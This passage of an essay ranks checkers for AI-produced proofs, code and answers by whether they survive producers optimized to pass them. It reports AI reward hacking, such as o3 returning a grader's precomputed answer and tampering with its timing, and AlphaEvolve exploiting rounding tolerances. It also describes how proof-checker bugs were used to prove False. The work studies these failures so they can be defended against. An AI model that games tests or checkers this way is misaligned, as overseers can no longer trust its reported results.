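Lean can also run a calculation as compiled machine code and use the result in a proof. This is much faster than running the calculation in the kernel, but the kernel then accepts the result without checking it. If the compiled code and Lean's logic ever give different values for the same expression, the contradiction yields a proof of False. In October 2025, Irving (2025) reported an expression that evaluates to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 in the kernel and 1 in compiled code. Böving fixed the bug in under five hours.

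The security company Trail of Bits found another case in 2026 while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code in a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at a position far past the end of the text, the function returns nothing according to Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The company used this mismatch to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed tick marks for the proof. Lean's developers fixed a memory error in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days.

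This bug was less serious than Kumar's because it left a trace. When a proof uses compiled code, its list of axioms contains an extra entry, and the Collatz proof had no such entry. But the trace is useful only to people who look at the list, and a training program that checks only for error messages would miss it.

Software that comes with a proof has a similar boundary. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing any compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent was set to attack the program without being told about the proofs. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the software on 105 million inputs, most produced by fuzzing,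 which means altering files automatically and watching for crashes.

It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is striking for this kind of software. It also found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. The program's archive reader, which had no proofs, used the file size in an archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

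The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine, numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes for a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the program could then write past the end of that memory. Every version of Lean up to then had the error.

The agent chose its 105 million inputs to cause trouble, so they are weak evidence of how common such bugs are. They are useful for showing where the failures occurred. Neither of the two failures contradicts the theorem, which is about what decompression returns when the runtime works as assumed. A user who read "verified" as "cannot crash" would have misunderstood what the agents had proved.

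### Statements that do not say what was meant

Even a perfect kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, and writes only that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The statement also needs to require that the output contains the same items as the input, and neither the kernel nor Comparator can detect that this requirement is missing.

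A statement can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion then follows from them. This happens in practice because people make mistakes when they translate informal problems into Lean by hand. One problem in miniF2F, a standard collection of school competition problems, had a faulty translation that two companies training provers had overlooked. DeepSeek-Prover V2 "solved" it by deriving a contradiction from the problem's assumptions, which is a valid proof that no kernel should reject.

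*ProofGate*, an audit of published AI-written proofs, checks separately whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and whether the problem is vacuous. It checks that the proof is genuine by inspecting the axioms and looking for banned tactics, and it checks for vacuity by searching for counterexamples. No kernel can compare the formal and informal statements, so *ProofGate* uses an alignment score for that. This score has an average error rate, like any other, and a producer that chooses its own formal statement could learn to exploit the score.

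Rute's proposal keeps the producer from choosing the statement, which removes the easiest form of cheating, but the person who writes the trusted file still has to get it right. That is manageable for a theorem that uses only standard definitions from Mathlib. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits mentions, has 13 million lines, but the theorem takes one line and uses only elementary ideas, so readers can check the statement and leave the rest to the kernel. A statement that needs many new definitions, such as a claim that an operating system is secure, is harder to get right because each definition can change what the theorem means.

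In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would soon fool experts. The one who expects this works on cybersecurity and formal verification, and the other writes and reviews Lean's extension programs. The first wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is wrong, either because of a bug or because it is subtly misstated. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also discuss the proof in public and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The loser gives the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

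Both expect more kernel bugs and expect models to exploit them. The pessimist argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, that reinforcement learning regularly produces cheating, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the Lean bugs on request or while trying to earn reward. Reviewers, including Claude, could see that the Collatz proof was a cheat, but the pessimist doubts that reviewers will keep catching such cheats as models improve.

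The optimist argues that a Lean proof can be inspected in many ways, so an exploit that gets past the kernel must also look normal under every other inspection. Most exploits are brittle. For instance, writing the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the kernel is involved. Code that tampers with Lean's workings also has to call certain unusual functions, which reviewers can search for. The optimist worries most that a small exploit could hide in millions of lines, and admits to having thought less about misstated theorems.

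The optimist has the better case for famous results, which attract experts who are already suspicious. But the bet covers only proofs that experts examine, so the pessimist could lose it and still be right about the danger. In training, a model may submit millions of proofs that nobody reads, and a flaw that a specialist would spot in an hour can be rewarded throughout.

### Scoring programs in mathematical search

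In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing or the function that minimizes some quantity. A program can score each candidate, and a higher score is supposed to mean a better object. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses such scores to guide a search. A language model rewrites programs that search for candidates, the scoring program rates the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round.

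In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it often exploited loose scoring. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, described a geometry problem that asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, so the first scoring program counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the distances between them all close enough to zero to be counted as equal.

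Exact arithmetic removes this loophole. If the coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, the program can compare squared distances without rounding. Where exact arithmetic was impractical, the researchers used conservative bounds. In interval arithmetic, for example, the program stores each quantity as a range certain to contain the true value and bases the score on the least favourable end, so uncertainty can only lower the score.

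Another loophole appears when a condition has to hold everywhere but the scoring program tests it only at sample points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the program tests it at points 0.001 apart. A producer can let the function dip below zero between them. A conservative program would also require a limit on how steep the function is. If the slope stays between −10 and 10, the function can fall by at most 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 from its value at the nearest sample point. A value of at least 0.005 at every sample point then guarantees that the function is never negative.

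The stricter program also rejects valid functions that touch zero, so it gives up some completeness to gain worst-case soundness. Its guarantee holds for every candidate, including those nobody thought of when writing the program.

### Coding agents that pass without doing the task

Software rarely allows this kind of repair, because developers can seldom state exactly what a program should do. They use tests instead, and agents that write code have learned to pass the tests without doing what the developers intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of difficult AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks.

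In the research tasks, o3 could usually see the code that calculated its score, and METR thought this explained the difference. The cheating was sometimes elaborate. Asked to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the grader's timing, so the result looked both correct and extremely fast.

Both figures describe o3, which newer models have long since replaced, but they still show that no single number can describe how often a model cheats. On one set of tasks, o3 cheated about 40 times as often as on the other.

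METR's figures include the number of attempts, which reports of individual failures usually leave out. The three bogus DeepSeek proofs show that the checking program could be fooled, but there may be others that nobody noticed. Nobody has published how many attempts OpenAI's models made before they found three ways to prove False, so readers can't calculate the chance of success per attempt from those bugs.

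Counts of reported bugs are a poor way to compare the soundness of different checkers. In March 2026, comparing Rocq's seven reported bugs with Lean's zero would have suggested that Lean's kernel was much safer. By mid-September, Lean's developers had fixed eight soundness problems in the kernel and the runtime beneath it. Some of those flaws probably existed in March and were exposed later by stronger models and more determined searching. A proof assistant or scoring program with no reported failures may be sound, or it may not have been attacked by anyone with the means and motive to break it.

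## How the ranking of domains changes under the stricter standard

Researchers rank domains by how easy they are to check, usually with mathematics and code near the top, and use these rankings to predict which tasks AI will learn soonest. Some domains change places if they are ranked instead by whether their checkers would still be right about the outputs of a producer that had learned to pass them.

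### The usual ranking

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a Sudoku. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
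- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- Its verdicts closely follow the quality of the solutions ("low noise").
- It can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists fewer conditions. In a November 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says a task suits this kind of training if the producer can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each one. He expects fast progress in maths, code and anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer, and slower progress in creative and strategic work.

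Neither list mentions a producer that exploits the checker. Low noise comes closest, but it is a correlation, which averages over some collection of solutions. A checker's verdicts can correlate almost perfectly with quality on honest solutions even if it always accepts a stray bracket. Some of the other properties make exploitation easier. Fast checks and unlimited attempts help a producer find flaws in the checker as well as solutions, and a producer can use a score that ranks solutions to see when it is getting closer to fooling the checker.

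Wei's examples show that how easy a task is to check doesn't determine how hard it is to fake. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, so Wei counts the task as having little asymmetry. But redoing the sum catches every wrong answer, so the worst-case rate W is zero. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working. That is reasonable if the builders were honest, but a producer optimized only to pass could build only the pages a visitor is likely to try.

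Even for Sudoku, soundness depends on the details of the checker. If the checker tests the rows, columns and boxes but not whether the printed digits are unchanged, a producer can pass by submitting the same completed grid for every puzzle.

### Nine kinds of checker

The table compares nine kinds of checker. "Missing" marks a gap in the table and does not mean that nobody has measured the figure.

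| Checker | Honest outputs | Outputs optimized to pass | Bound against every producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of a computation | Accepts every honest proof by design; error rate in use missing | Attack proved false results in one commercial non-interactive system | Yes, if interactive; otherwise only for limited producers in an idealized model |
| Formal proof, statement fixed by people | Error rate missing | Eight soundness problems fixed in Lean by mid-September 2026; number of attempts missing | W is zero if the logic and software are sound |
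| Formal proof, statement written by the producer | Rate of mismatched statements missing | Missing | None for whether the statement has the intended meaning |
| Numerical constructions | Missing | AlphaEvolve often exploited loose scoring; rate missing | Yes, with exact arithmetic or conservative bounds |
| Short maths answers matched by rules | Over 99% of accepted answers right; 86% of right answers accepted (Huang and colleagues) | Reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades in one training run | None known |
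| The same answers, with a model judging those the rules reject | Over 98% of accepted answers right; about 3 points more of the right answers accepted (Huang and colleagues) | Judges accepted 0% to 78% of junk, depending on the judge and the junk; one training run collapsed | None known |
| Code with tests | 1.5% of a weak model's wrong programs accepted, 31% of GPT-4o's (Iyengar) | No growth in false acceptances with small models; o3 cheated in 0.7% to 30% of attempts | None known |
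| Rubric-marked science and medicine | Strong grader agreed with a panel on 92% of criteria, weak grader on 76% to 83% (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits from the strong grader, and up to 75% from the weak one | None known |
| Expert judgement | Researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals before discussion; error rate missing | Missing for experts; other evaluators accepted 48% to 70% of a trained model's wrong outputs | None known |

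Cryptographic proofs still rank highest. In Protocolized's *Bridge Atlas Episode 5*, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation describes using a SNARK instead of having thousands of computers execute the same blockchain transactions. A SNARK is a short proof that one party makes and everyone else can check in milliseconds.

Numerical constructions can rank high or low, depending on how the scoring program handles rounding. Wei's model case is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Wei says this problem has all five properties, but none of them covers how the program decides whether two hexagons overlap. If the program ignores overlaps of up to a millionth to allow for rounding, a search for the highest score will tend to use that allowance, and its record may be false. If the program instead requires a gap of at least a millionth, and its rounding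 errors are smaller than that, every arrangement it accepts is valid, though the outer hexagon will be very slightly larger than necessary.

### Why rigid rules overtake a more accurate judge

A language model that judges short maths answers has an advantage over rules on Wei's list because it recognizes correct answers in more forms. But once producers optimize their answers to pass, rules rank above many model judges. Rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which does less damage in training than a model judge accepting wrong ones.

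The same reversal appears between model judges. Huang and colleagues tested several on right answers that the rules had rejected. General-verifier recognized the most, 86%, while the smallest xVerify model recognized only 62%. But when wrong answers opened with an assurance that they were correct, general-verifier accepted 22% and the small xVerify model accepted none. Both were tested with the same kinds of attack on the same problems, so this comparison is fairer than most in the table. The result of zero covers only this one trick, and with about 471 problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

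The rules are safer, but they accepted only 78% of right answers on one of the harder question collections. In the training run where the original judge supplemented the rules and nothing went wrong, the producer's best average score was 58.3%, compared with 55.1% for the rules alone. The gap was 3.2 points when rules graded the benchmarks and 2.0 points when GPT-4o graded them. A developer who can stop training as soon as junk appears may reasonably accept the risk of using a model judge for that gain.

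The rules also check only the final answer, so "maths" has at least two places in the ranking, depending on whether the user needs that answer or the argument for it.

### Tested code falls away from formal proof

Karpathy groups maths and code together, and Wei considers a coding problem easy to check once it has tests with ample coverage. A few well-chosen tests may be enough for honest programs. But a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and even the hardened test suites in Chuyifei Zhang's training study had only about 105 tests per exercise. A producer that knows the tests can pass by handling only the tested inputs. A formal proof covers every input because the proof assistant's kernel checks a general argument.

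Code falls so far in the ranking mainly because there is no bound on how often incorrect programs pass, so the meaning of a pass depends on who or what wrote the program. The experiments alone would not justify so large a drop, because Zhang's small models did little harm and o3's cheating varied about fortyfold between two sets of tasks.

Better tests can restore part of the guarantee. Suppose the checker draws 105 random inputs after the producer has submitted its program. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁵, or about 0.5%, regardless of who wrote it. A program that is wrong on only 1% of inputs still passes about 35% of the time, so catching rare failures requires other methods. These probabilities hold only if someone can work out the right output for each random input and the program cannot reach the grader. o3 returned the grader's own copy of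 the answer, which random inputs would not have prevented.

Formal proof stays near the top if the statement is right and the software is current. After the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) recommended that anyone who handles malicious proofs update the independent checker nanoda too. It also promised to invest in more testing and independent checkers.

Kernel bugs are unusually easy to recover from in formal proof. Once the developers have repaired a kernel, users can run it on every stored proof and find those that relied on the bug, whereas repeating a human review takes about as much work as the first one did. But rechecking cannot undo what a model learned from false rewards during training, so a kernel bug may do more lasting damage when the kernel is used to train a model.

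### One release of mathematics, two standards of checking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all written by an unreleased model. OpenAI announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with procedures for revising papers. The results range across geometry, algebra and computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It also reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

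The rest depended on people or models reading ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's notes on the collection said that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues". In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the sum-check protocol, listed more than 100 groups of related results, with a badge on those that had a Lean formalization.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. It is unclear whether any of the three had Lean code. The withdrawals suggest that the papers had no complete formal proof of their main results, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. They could still have had Lean code for only part of the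 argument or for a different statement.

By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level. Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts is about 0.4%, but that figure depends on how many papers somebody had read closely by then, so it is not an error rate.

Selection makes informal checking harder. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on the 372 where it reported success or progress. Suppose a model solves 340 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the others. A sound kernel would accept none of the wrong proofs, but a reviewer who accepts every right proof and 1% of wrong ones would accept about 37 wrong proofs, so nearly one in ten accepted proofs would be wrong.

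The Lean proofs had a different weakness. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended result can take much less work than reading the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, produced by an earlier version of its model Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account that the model formalized its own results, so the model wrote the statements that Lean checked. But noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the release listed each main result with its formal statement and the axioms it used, so a specialist could read 12 statements instead of 249 pages. At that time the only review on record was by AI agents, which can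 make mistakes themselves. Once people have read and approved the statements, these proofs are as good as proofs of statements that people wrote.

A single announcement can also combine both standards. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One exception would disprove it, and according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers also claim there are infinitely many exceptions. A reader who knows only that "the proof passed Lean" could easily assume that the reported check covered this broader claim, when it covered only the existence of one exception.

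### Open-ended work was already near the bottom

Wei ranks fact-checking essays low even for honest work, and cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. An optimizing producer can exploit this by writing more claims than the reviewer has time to check. Suppose 100 claims take an hour to write and ten hours to check, and the reviewer has one hour. If one claim is false and the reviewer checks ten at random, the reviewer misses it 90% of the time, and more often if the producer adds more claims.

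Sometimes only one person can check an output. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* describes an AI-written biography of the software developer Tim Bray, which Bray himself read. It had some big errors and many subtle ones that only Bray would have noticed, and some of its cited sources did not support the text. The facts were objective, which is the first of Wei's properties, but that would have helped almost no other reader reject the errors.

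Rubrics make marking faster and more consistent, but they raise open-ended work in the ranking only to the extent that their criteria cover what people care about. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they used the rubric.

The gap between open-ended work and exact domains may widen as producers improve. A sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs however capable the producer is, while a more persuasive writer may well be better at misleading a person who has ten minutes to judge an argument. But graders are also improving, and the strong rubric grader resisted exploitation much better than the weak one. It is reasonable to expect the gap to widen, but this can't be established without figures for experts judging work optimized to persuade them.

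### Objections to the stricter ranking

Ranking by W alone would be nearly useless, because a carefully built test suite would tie with a program that accepts everything. Lean's kernel would have tied with both until developers repaired it. A useful ranking of practical checkers has to specify the producer's budget.

The number of attempts the producer makes can change the ranking. Suppose checker A always accepts one bad string, which makes up one in a million of the producer's outputs, and rejects every other wrong output. Checker B accepts each wrong output with an independent chance of 1%. A looks far better if the producer makes a single honest attempt, or makes 100 attempts and submits whatever passes. But a training run of four million outputs has about a 98% chance of including A's bad string. If the producer then learns to repeat the string, it passes A every time but B only 1% of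 the time.

A useful entry in the ranking would therefore be narrower than "maths is easy to check". It might record that rule matching showed no sign of exploitation by a 7-billion-parameter model over several million training responses. It should also note whether the producer could read the checker's code, because a model that can read the code may find in minutes an exploit that random sampling would take years to produce.

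A second objection is that domains don't have fixed positions, because the order depends on the checkers people have built. The difference between general-verifier and xVerify supports this, as does the hexagon example. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Preparation can also make a checker harder to fool, if people write an exact specification or replace rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic.

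How far a domain can rise in the ranking depends on whether people can precisely define a correct output. A sorting function can move from tests to formal proof because people can state exactly what sorting means. Nobody can yet do this for good medical advice, so a better grader can move it up the ranking but cannot provide a soundness bound that holds for every producer.

The evidence also comes from studies with different models, attacks and measurements, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. The checkers that look worst may just be the ones researchers have attacked hardest, and an empty cell is not evidence of safety. The difference between a proved bound of 10⁻¹⁸ and an observed acceptance rate of 50% is still meaningful because it is so large, and so is a difference between two judges that were tested with the same attacks in one study.

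The order of tested code and rubric marking is much less certain. In Zhang's experiments, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, while the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong rubric grader's new credits. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of whole programs and the second is a share of newly credited criteria. Also, about half of the programs that failed the extra tests were not wrong. To settle the order, researchers would need to run the same producer against each checker, with the same budget, on tasks whose right answers they already knew.
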